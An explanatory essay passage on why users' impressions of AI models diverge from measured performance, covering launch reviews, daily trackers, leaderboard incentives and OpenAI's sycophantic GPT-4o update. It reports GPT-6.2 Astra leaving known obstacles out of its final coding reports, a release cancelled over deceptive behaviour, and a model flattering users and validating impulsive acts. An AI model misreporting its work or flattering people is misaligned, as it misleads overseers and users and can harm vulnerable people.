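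Still, the result gives a rough idea of which complaints rising standards can explain. A rise of 1.71 points a month means that voters reject about 10 more pairs in every hundred after six months, so a company's ratings would fall even if it left its model unchanged. But the rise over a week is less than half a point. When many people say that a product became much worse on a particular day, a bug is a better explanation than a slow rise in standards.

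### Bad luck and daily trackers

Chance can also produce a bad day when the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model fails one task in ten and a user gives it 20 tasks a day. The user will see two failures on an average day, but five or more on about 4% of days. Over 20 working days, there is a 59% chance of at least one such day. Among 100,000 people with the same habits, more than 4,000 would see five or more failures on any given day, and they are the ones with a reason to post about it.

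People then see what they expect. The developer in the Hacker News thread had several times announced an improvement that had not reached users, and they responded with praise because they thought the missing quality had returned. Another programmer felt that Claude and Codex got worse in the European afternoon, when Americans start work, but admitted that their own tiredness might be the reason.

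Independent trackers try to replace these impressions with a daily test. MarginLab built what may be the best-known one, for Claude Code, in response to Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab as saying it has no affiliation with the companies that make the leading models. Every day the tracker runs the latest version of Claude Code on 50 programming tasks and records the share solved. Because it runs the same program that customers use, it can detect faults in the harness as well as in the model.

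*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the smallest change that the tracker counts as statistically significant. A real drop of exactly that size would be detected only about half the time, because chance would push the measured drop below the threshold as often as above it. The last column therefore estimates the real drop that the tracker would detect 80% of the time, which is about 1.43 times the threshold.

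| Tasks | Time at 50 tasks a day | Significant change (points) | Drop caught 80% of the time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 13.8 | 20 |
| 350 | 1 week | 4.8 | 7 |
| 1,400 | 4 weeks | 2.3 | 3 |

A single day's test can detect only a very large drop in quality. Daily testing also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 18 days a year would show a significant change even if the model hadn't changed, and half of those would look like drops.

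In late January 2026, the tracker showed a significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. One of the creators of SWE-bench, the family of tests that the tasks come from, replied on Hacker News that much of the movement could be chance, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Another reader asked why the graph began on 8 January, since starting from an unusually good day would make later results look like a decline. Anthropic found a fault in the harness that month, but it lasted only from 26 to 28 January, too short to explain a month of lower scores.

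Such a tracker could have missed some of the faults of spring 2026. The lower reasoning effort lasted 34 days, or 1,700 tasks, so a drop of three points would probably have shown up. The instruction to write less lasted only four days, or 200 tasks. With that many tasks, the smallest drop the tracker can detect is about 7 points, far above the 3% drop that Anthropic found. The tracker would probably have missed the deletion bug at any sample size, because tests don't normally leave a task alone for an hour and then come back to it.

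Brown describes a second tracker in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*. He reports that Claude Code solved about 54% of its tasks with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7, while three successive versions of Codex scored between 54% and 58%. He gives each version its own baseline, the median of its first 14 days, so that an older model's lower scores don't look like a fault. His evidence for a recent decline in Claude Code is that "today's pass rate" was about 52%, even though he warns readers not to trust one bad day. He also sells access to competing models and cites the decline as a reason to be able to switch between them.

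Both trackers measure how well models program, where automatic tests can check whether a solution works. A daily test of stories or advice would need people or model judges to score the output. If people scored it, their rising standards could look like a decline in the model.

### The complaints about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited group of organisations and then to paying users over the following days, as Willison reported at the time. Within two weeks, some of the early praise had turned into complaints. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技 described them on 15 September in *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* ("OpenAI starts fixing GPT-6 Astra's loss of intelligence", 2026).

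According to the article, Chinese-language users had the worst experience, and many of them believed that OpenAI was sending their requests to weaker models. Users elsewhere had trouble connecting. The article attributes the problems to a shortage of computing power, but cites no statement from OpenAI and no test repeated over time. As evidence that OpenAI was fixing the problem, it cites a new version of the ChatGPT and Codex app, which some users said had helped a little. People have praised fixes that never reached them, so these users' reports are weak evidence that there had been a fault or that the update repaired it.

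The product did change during those weeks. OpenAI announced an update to the Codex harness alongside the model. *GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a new system for managing the model's context and two releases of the program on launch day, although the second only corrected a description. Some settings that had worked with earlier models no longer did. Someone who moved to Astra in September therefore got a new model and a new harness together, and could easily have blamed the model for a problem with the harness. But none of these changes is known to have made anyone's results worse.

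Standards of the kind Chen and colleagues measured rise too slowly to be the main cause. At the 2023–24 rate, the rise would add about 0.7 percentage points to the share of rejected responses over the 12 days between the launch and the article. Disappointment with Astra in particular could have set in faster, because its users had just read that it was astonishing. Chance probably contributed too, since many of the people who praised Astra most in its first days would have been lucky with their first few requests.

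The claim about weaker models is the easiest to check. 快科技 recommends a web page that gives the user three random challenges to put to the model. Models show characteristic patterns when asked for random numbers, so the page uses the answers to guess which model produced them. This could detect a substitution, but the article does not report how often the page is wrong, and a different system prompt or reasoning setting might change the patterns. The article also suggests having Astra draw a bird on a bicycle, but one drawing isn't enough to show which model made it.

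It is not known whether OpenAI sent some users' requests to other models, whether it changed Astra's default settings after launch, or whether Astra's results on any fixed set of tasks fell between 3 and 15 September. A user who had saved a few dozen prompts and responses from the first week, along with the settings and app version, could have rerun the prompts in the second week and compared the old and new responses blind.

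## How do early impressions shape beliefs about progress?

Users who complained in mid-September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had declined were comparing it with a reputation less than two weeks old. Much of that reputation came from people who had used the model before its public release and others who had only read about it.

### Who speaks first at a launch

The company releasing a model is the first to describe it and decides who else can do so early. OpenAI held a closed press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended it by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI had also given VentureBeat its launch materials in advance. Such materials let reporters publish within minutes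 of a release, and they get the company's own description of the model into the first articles.

Testers with early access often publish on launch day, when interest is high and few readers can check what they write. They gain an audience and a lot of free computing. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra before the launch. That many tokens would cost more than $20,000 at list prices, which ranged from $1 per million for input the model had already processed to $50 per million for output. The newsletter called the model a fully capable AI engineer. It also disclosed that it was doing similar work with rival models, and that it wrote about OpenAI's because OpenAI had given it the most generous trial limits. Generous access can therefore decide which model gets a long, detailed review, even if it doesn't affect the reviewer's opinion.

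Some newsletter writers publish before they have tried the model. Alberto, who writes *The Algorithmic Bridge*, based an enthusiastic post about GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's announcement and the testimonials of early testers. Alberto disclosed this, but a reader who counted the post as another favourable review would have counted the same testers' opinions twice.

Videos about new models are likely to overrepresent visual work, because a playable game or a three-dimensional scene works better on screen than a slightly improved contract. People who make newsletters and videos also earn money from subscriptions, sponsors and courses, so they have more to gain from publishing strong opinions quickly than from testing for another month.

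Many ordinary users have already read other people's opinions of a new model by the time they try it. In the experiment by Morabito and colleagues, people's expectations still affected their ratings after they had used a model. Users have little to gain from posting unless they are delighted or annoyed. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 users find a new model slightly better, 200 notice no difference and 100 find it much worse. If 1% of the first group and 30% of the last group post about it, and nobody else does, there will be seven positive posts and 30 negative ones. About 81% of the posts will be negative, although most users think the model has improved.

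### What an anecdote can support

People use anecdotes about AI to support three different claims. The most modest claim is that a model failed at a particular task. A saved prompt and response can show this, and the failure may matter a lot to the person who needed the work done.

A claim that one model is worse than another requires testing both on the same tasks, several times, with comparable settings and software. The claim also has to specify the kind of work, because a model can get better at science and worse at following instructions.

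Showing that progress in AI has slowed requires results from many models, released over time by different companies. One disappointing release may mean only that the company made a poor choice or focused on abilities the disappointed user doesn't need.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The company had reportedly cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over deceptive behaviour (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

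Some of the harshest reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra came from people OpenAI had given early access. Theo Browne, a programmer who makes videos about software, called it OpenAI's worst model launch ever. Matt Shumer, a former chief executive of the writing company HyperWrite, found the model basically unusable. Both verdicts appear in 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) ("OpenAI flops! GPT-6.2 Astra called 'worst ever', staff drop it overnight").

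*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Browne had the model try to rewrite TypeScript, a large piece of programming software, in another language, and that it made no progress in seven days. The article also reports that one project performed worse after days of attempted improvements. Other early users complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned assignments too soon and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to understand.

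The same testers also praised the model. Browne thought it was excellent at reviewing work, world-class at 3D and games, and extraordinarily good at operating a computer, and he found its code markedly better. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 tested the model and judged the bad reviews somewhat unfair (*GPT-6.2 Astra刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤*, 2026).

The headline about staff abandoning the model shows how a launch story can become exaggerated. 新智元 cites several unnamed sources for its claim that OpenAI's engineers had switched to the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. But OpenAI had itself announced that many employees used Sol as their default model, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Choosing a cheaper, faster model for everyday work is weak evidence about the quality of the more expensive one.

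Independent tests found a stronger model overall. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra on the company's general index and came second only to Claude Fable 5.2. It did no better than its predecessor on the company's index of programming agents. These results match some of the early impressions and leave others untested:

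| Early impression | Closest measurement | What the measurement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent 3D work | First in a 3D test with human graders, 1,318 points to 1,271 for Claude Fable 5.2 | Supports it |
| Better code | No change on the programming-agent index | Little, because an agent can solve the same number of tasks with cleaner code |
| Stops too soon | More final responses that leave out a known obstacle | Partial support |
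| Confusing summaries | The same figure | Supports a complaint about missing information, but not about unclear writing |
| Unproductive loops | None of these measurements | Nothing |

The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the release, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra left an obstacle it knew about out of its final response in 22.28% of coding tasks, compared with 11.09% for GPT-6 Astra. For example, a programmer might read that a feature is ready without learning that the model couldn't run the tests. The model would seem to have stopped early and hidden the fact.

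This is good evidence that the new model was worse at reporting problems, especially since OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fault. It doesn't show that the model solved fewer tasks. It also has no bearing on whether the model went round in circles, damaged working code or wrote confusing sentences, so it can't explain Browne's lost week.

Even this doubling would be hard to notice in use. If the same rates held in everyday work and tasks were independent, someone who gave GPT-6.2 Astra ten tasks would have a 92% chance of encountering the fault at least once, compared with 69% for GPT-6 Astra. A user who encountered the fault in November but not in September could easily have had the same experience with two identical models. Reliably detecting a difference of this size takes about 170 tasks with each model.

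OpenAI offered another explanation for the bad reviews. Keverenge reports that Thibault Sottiaux, a member of its staff, said the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch and that some reviewers had missed them. If Browne's seven days ended at the launch, about half of them came before the changes. A review based on an early version may not match the product that is released.

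But the complaints continued after everyone had the released version. Ten days after the launch, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found that most feedback was still negative. It describes a model that can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded on launch day that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz's summary isn't a survey, and the people he read had probably seen the early reviews, but together with Altman's admission it means that last-minute changes don't adequately explain the complaints.

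Users and benchmarks may disagree partly because of how the benchmarks work. A test supplies a clear task and stops when the model has finished, so it can miss a model's failure to understand a vague request or keep a long project on track. Mowshowitz also thinks the model is very good at producing output that AI graders favor, which would raise its scores on tests that use them. Pleasing AI graders can't explain its lead in 3D work, which people graded.

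The tests also disagree about how far users can trust GPT-6.2 Astra, since a model can get better at asking permission while getting worse at admitting what went wrong. Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of GDPx, Kan and colleagues' test of valuable professional work. That was four times the previous best, largely because Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data.

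### Eleven weeks earlier

GPT-6 Astra was received much more warmly. Brockman called it a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Alberto joked that its one big problem was being "too good" and reported that the announcement had become OpenAI's most liked post ever.

One of the most striking claims in the launch announcement was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model reached 99.9% in one of two setups but no more than 62.7% in the other. A reader who saw only the announcement would not have known how much the setup mattered.

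People who had used the model for several days gave more mixed reviews. Creator Economy, a sponsored newsletter that was also promoting its author's video tutorial on building games with Astra, praised the model's games, strategic advice and computer use. But in less than a week, the author found that it often explained how to do a task instead of doing it, and that it ignored parts of his written instructions for producing a podcast. He decided to keep the older GPT-5.6 Sol for most routine work. Katie Parrott of the media company Every reported that the team there would try Astra for writing, consulting and visual prototypes but keep using Claude Fable 5.1 for complicated products.

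Four days after the launch, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) accepted in *Astra for Coding* that the model was incredibly impressive. But he wondered whether AI engineering was demanding ever more effort without improving what people produced. A higher benchmark score wouldn't settle that question, which is about the benefits of better models.

Some of the faults people complained about in November were already present in September. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra warned that it could stop when a user expected it to continue, and the model was already leaving out known obstacles in about one coding task in nine. The reception changed from celebration to mockery, while the general index rose by five points and one form of dishonesty doubled. Changing expectations probably explain part of that shift. In September, reviewers were seeing many of these abilities for the first time. By November,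 Astra's users took them for granted and had had time to tire of its faults.

### GPT-4.5 and Karpathy's poll

Early impressions have misled people before. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had early access, thought it was a little better than GPT-4 at almost everything, in ways that were hard to point to. He posted five pairs of the models' responses to humorous prompts on X, without saying which model had written which, and asked readers to vote.

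GPT-4.5 won one of the five polls, with 56% of the vote. In the other four it got 43%, 35%, 35% and 36%. Karpathy had preferred GPT-4.5's response in all five, and afterwards wondered whether the voters had poor taste or he did.

The poll was blind and attracted many voters, so random error probably had little effect on the individual results. But it tested only five prompts, all chosen by one person. If two models are equally good and each prompt is like a coin toss, there is a 37.5% chance that one of them will win at least four. More voters would not have helped, because they would have been reading the same ten responses.

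Within days, votes on Arena, where visitors choose their own prompts, contradicted the poll. GPT-4.5 entered Arena's text ranking in first place with about 3,000 votes. In November 2026 it still ranked above the later GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 for creative writing. Karpathy's impression that it was an improvement has therefore held up better than the poll result, although Arena's votes don't measure whether those particular jokes were funny.

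Some commentators also took GPT-4.5 as a sign that making models larger no longer helped much. It was expensive, and its advantages were easy to miss. But OpenAI's own launch figures showed fast progress elsewhere. On a school mathematics competition, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, while o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason before answering, scored 87.3%. OpenAI had released o3-mini four weeks before GPT-4.5.

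### GPT-5 and the talk of a slowdown

The reaction to GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had a larger influence on beliefs about progress. People had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4, and OpenAI had raised their expectations. On the first day, a fault in the system that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower versions made it seem, in Altman's words, "way dumber". OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but soon restored it after protests. The critic Gary Marcus called the new model overdue, overhyped and underwhelming, and Cal Newport raised the possibility in *The New Yorker* that AI might not get much better.

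Measurements at the time showed steady improvement. METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, compared with about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released that April. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 solved four of the 48 problems (8.3%) on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

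Later results contradict the idea that progress had stalled. On GDPval, GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of comparisons with human experts' work, and GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% four months after GPT-5's release. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of a revised version of FrontierMath, though the revision could hardly account for a rise from 8% to 98%.

People who disliked GPT-5's writing may still have been right, since it ranked 92 places below GPT-4.5 for creative writing on Arena. A novelist who switched from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 could reasonably have said that the new model was worse for fiction. But it was a mistake to treat that decline, or a fault on launch day, as evidence about AI in general.

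Frequent releases make this mistake easier. On Arena's scale, a model that improves by 150 points in one step should beat its predecessor about 70% of the time, which many users would notice. If the company splits the same improvement into five releases of 30 points, each new model should beat its predecessor only about 54% of the time, and every launch will seem disappointing to many people. People who compared GPT-5 with o3 saw one of the smaller steps, while comparing it with the original GPT-4 would have shown a much larger one.

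### Does online opinion follow performance?

Few studies have compared what people post about new models with how those models perform. The closest evidence comes from two studies that didn't examine social media posts. Chen and colleagues found that Arena's voters became harsher towards unchanged models, which suggests that average sentiment could fall while performance stays the same or improves. Morabito and colleagues found that people's changing opinions of a model didn't correspond to the quality of their work with it.

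A direct study would have to use a fixed rule to collect every post about several models, because a researcher who searches for complaints will find them. It would then separate opinions about fiction, programming and price, and compare each group with blind results on the same kind of work. Repeating this a month after each launch would show whether early reviews match what users later think. The researchers would also need some users who hadn't read the reviews, to tell whether the reviews predicted later opinions or influenced them.

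## What do AI companies do when approval becomes the target?

A company can train its next model to produce the kind of responses that people liked in the last one, and it has good reasons to. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a high place in a public ranking affects which model people use, how much publicity a company gets, and eventually its funding and revenue. But people sometimes approve of a response for reasons that have little to do with its quality, and training on their approval makes those reasons matter more.

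### Training on approval

The company first trains a reward model on people's choices between responses, then uses the reward model's scores to train the language model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage, called reinforcement learning. The company gives the language model a prompt, rates the responses it writes, and adjusts it to make highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI combines several kinds of rating, which it calls reward signals, covering whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

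A small bias toward longer responses can grow through training. In Arena's votes from 2024, a moderately longer response had about a 56% chance of beating an equally good one. Suppose a reward model learns this preference and scores each response by adding its quality and length, with length counting half as much. The company has its model write 16 responses to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one. If quality and length vary independently, the chosen responses will average 1.6 standard deviations better than usual and 0.8 standard deviations longer. A model trained on them will write better and longer responses to all prompts, and the next round of training will start from that model.

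Training on a flawed score can still improve a model, especially at first. Later rounds are riskier because quality becomes harder to raise as the model approaches the limit of its abilities, but the model can always add another paragraph or compliment. The reward model was also trained on responses of ordinary length, so it has no examples of people rejecting very long ones. It may keep giving higher scores to longer responses well past the point where readers would have lost patience.

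### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. When one user jokingly proposed opening a café for soggy cereal, the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. This example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI found that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

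The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy (its tendency to flatter or agree with people) on too much focus on short-term feedback. The company's second explanation was more specific. The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

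A made-up example shows how this could happen. A user shows the model a weak business plan. A frank response scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on the signal based on user feedback, while a flattering response scores 5 and 8. If user feedback makes up 20% of the total, the frank response wins by 6.6 to 5.6. If it makes up 50%, the flattering response wins by 6.5 to 6.0. The two tie at 40%. Training favours whichever response scores higher, so near that point a small change in the weighting can turn a frank model into a flattering one.

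Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run automated tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Those results looked good too. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the test preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

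OpenAI also has experienced staff spend time with each new model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said the update felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says the hands-on testing did not explicitly identify flattery, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update went too far in validating users and prolonging conversations, and that staff set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI had to weigh these concerns against good test results. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

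The staff had informally noticed something that the measurements missed. OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged flattery, but the launch process included no test for it. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and they did. A larger test would have given the same result with more confidence. The staff were reaching an absolute verdict by comparing the model with their idea of how it should behave.

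But this is one case, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. If they object to every second update, being right about this one is less impressive. They also knew the product well and had spent a lot of time with the new version, so their success is little evidence for the judgement of someone who tries three prompts on launch day.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

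Another promise, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, may help less than it seems to. The flattering version also did well on how often people returned, and a person may return every day for months because a chatbot is useful or because they have come to depend on it. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. It is hard to separate cause from effect in this study, since people who are already lonely may use a chatbot more.

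Withdrawing the update didn't end the problem. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was among the updates Sam Altman, the chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI didn't return to an earlier version because it wanted to keep this one's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. These cases show why flattery is more than an irritation, though an update that lasted a few days can't account for all of them.

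### Llama 4 Maverick

OpenAI made its model more flattering by accident. The same month, Meta entered Arena with a model it had tuned for conversation, but released a different one to the public.

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd*, published on 5 April 2025, announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had an Arena score of 1,417. That put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta's materials described this version as "optimized for conversationality", and that researchers noticed it was not the model people could download. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena before the launch.

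Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the model's battles and adding the downloadable version to the site. In a statement quoted by Willison, it said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and it promised to change its policies. According to The Verge, Meta had not explicitly broken the rules at the time. Arena's current rules require a company to release the same model that it tests.

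In the published battles, the experimental model Meta had tuned gave consistently longer and more heavily formatted responses than its opponents, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena's voters tend to reward these features.

The downloadable version ranked only 32nd, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Style may not explain the whole fall from second place. A version tuned for conversation may have been better at conversation, and many models have similar scores, so a modest difference can move a model down many places. But developers couldn't use the announced score to judge the model they were getting. Willison told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use the model that had received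 it.

Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also happened to perform well on Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the test questions of other benchmarks. He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to software that still needed stabilising.

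When Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left to found his own company, he told the *Financial Times*, in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This suggests that the practice went beyond Arena, but it doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, because a company can pick the best version for each test without training any of them on the questions. LeCun added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved.

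Zuckerberg later put Alexandr Wang, a start-up founder, in charge of reviving the company's AI work. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) calls the resulting model, Muse Spark, Meta's most credible so far.

### Leaderboards as a game

Meta's choice may have as much to do with how leaderboards work as with Meta itself. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) used game theory to work out what any company would do if it cared only about its rank and its costs.

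Their game has two kinds of player. A benchmark designer first decides how to test the models. The companies then decide, all at once, how much to spend on training that raises their score on that benchmark without making the model better in general. Each model has a true level of quality, which the companies know and the designer doesn't. A company's payoff is simple:

payoff = reward for its rank − cost of the extra training

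The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company could do better by changing only its own. They proved that in any such equilibrium, no company does extra training and the models rank in order of true quality. But an equilibrium exists only if no company would gain more by overtaking the one ranked just above it than doing so would cost.

Suppose that company A's model scores 80 without extra training and company B's scores 79. First place is worth $6 million more than second, and each extra point costs $1 million. B can take first place for slightly over $1 million, so it does. A then spends enough to get back in front, and B responds. Once A reaches 85, B would have to spend more than $6 million to overtake it, so B stops spending. A no longer needs its extra training and could save $5 million by dropping it, but then B would have a reason to start again,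 so no combination of spending is stable.

The main problem in this account is that companies spend endlessly on small gains, and the ranking depends on who spent last. This should be worst where models have similar scores, as they do at the top of Arena, and where the winner gets most of the rewards. The abstract's claim that current benchmarks have no equilibrium is broader than the proof, which applies only if at least one company would gain enough from overtaking a rival to justify the expense. That is plausible for a famous leaderboard but less so for an obscure one.

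In the proposed remedy, called tune-before-test, the designer trains every model on the same small set of examples of the task before testing it. This lets companies that haven't prepared their models catch up, because models that are already prepared gain little from the extra training. Companies then have less to gain from further preparation, since the first few thousand examples usually help much more than later ones.

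Chen and colleagues illustrated the remedy with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model and Winogrande, a test of whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without shared training, one of the smaller models needed 18 extra training steps, of eight examples each, to overtake the next size up. After 3,000 steps of shared training, the smaller model would have needed at least 384,668 extra steps. The second number is extrapolated from curves fitted to runs of about 3,000 steps, so its exact size is unreliable, but the curves flatten quickly.

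Tune-before-test would be much harder to apply to stories or advice. Winogrande has an answer key, so training on its examples teaches a model to give correct answers. The equivalent for Arena would be to train every model on visitors' votes. A company that had tuned its model for those votes would lose its advantage, but only because every model would now write the long, cheerful responses that voters like. Equalizing the models' preparation can't improve what a benchmark measures. The designer also has to be able to train every model, and many companies don't release their weights.

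Chen and colleagues mention that the game also leaves out two features of real leaderboards, random error in the scores and companies' uncertainty about their competitors. Their model also treats extra training as pure waste, but some of the training that wins votes for a chatbot presumably improves it by making it more pleasant or clearer to read.

A more recent paper, *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), reaches a less gloomy result. It assumes that companies want to win as many comparisons as possible and can divide their spending among abilities such as coding and mathematics. A slightly better AI model then wins slightly more often, so overtaking a rival brings no sudden jump in wins. Stable outcomes exist if the returns on spending diminish quickly enough.

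In this model, competing for the same votes doesn't have to make all AI models alike, as is commonly feared, though it can when companies are good at the same things. In one example, two companies are each four times as effective as the other at improving a different ability, and each spends only on its own strength. In data from Arena and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Raman and colleagues found that companies improved most in the categories where they lagged but kept their particular strengths. The top of the ranking became more crowded, while usage spread across more companies. The data can't show how much of this was due to leaderboards, since companies also compete for customers who never look at one.

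### The removal of GPT-4o

In April 2025, users complained that GPT-4o was too flattering. When OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT at the launch of GPT-5 that August, other users protested. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Many users found it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend.

OpenAI gave in within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and the company restored the model for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these users had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

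OpenAI says that the protest also directly shaped two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm. The company was under commercial pressure to please users as well. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

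On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's daily users in the hundreds of millions, which would make the group several times larger. OpenAI also seems to have counted free users, who had no access to GPT-4o. If so, the percentage understates the model's popularity among those who could use it.

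The remaining users were deeply attached to GPT-4o. During a live podcast with Altman in February, the hosts received thousands of messages about the model. One user wrote on X that every model can say "I love you" but that only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Some users began building their own versions through OpenAI's API. This time OpenAI went ahead and removed the model from ChatGPT on the planned date, though its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* told developers that the model would remain available through the API.

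Flattery alone doesn't explain these users' preference. The model that OpenAI restored in August was not the version it had withdrawn in April, and someone can reasonably prefer a warm chatbot for brainstorming. But it is hard to tell from a thumbs-up whether a user liked the warmth or the flattery, and the new model was better in ways that its users may not have noticed. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory worked with Common Sense Media to compare the two models, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems and at giving specific advice about them. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

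### Why companies still listen to users

If OpenAI ignored what ChatGPT's users liked, it would probably make a worse product. The company still considers its feedback buttons useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, similarly defended tracking whether people return, which she said "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". For a bedtime story or a joke, the user's enjoyment is most of what there is to measure.

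Users can also correct a company's mistakes. The April update had passed OpenAI's own tests, and public ridicule helped end it within days. Anthropic restored Claude Code's higher reasoning effort in 2026 after customers complained about the lower default. In both cases the company had numbers that supported its decision, but users noticed a drawback that was missing from those numbers or understated in them.

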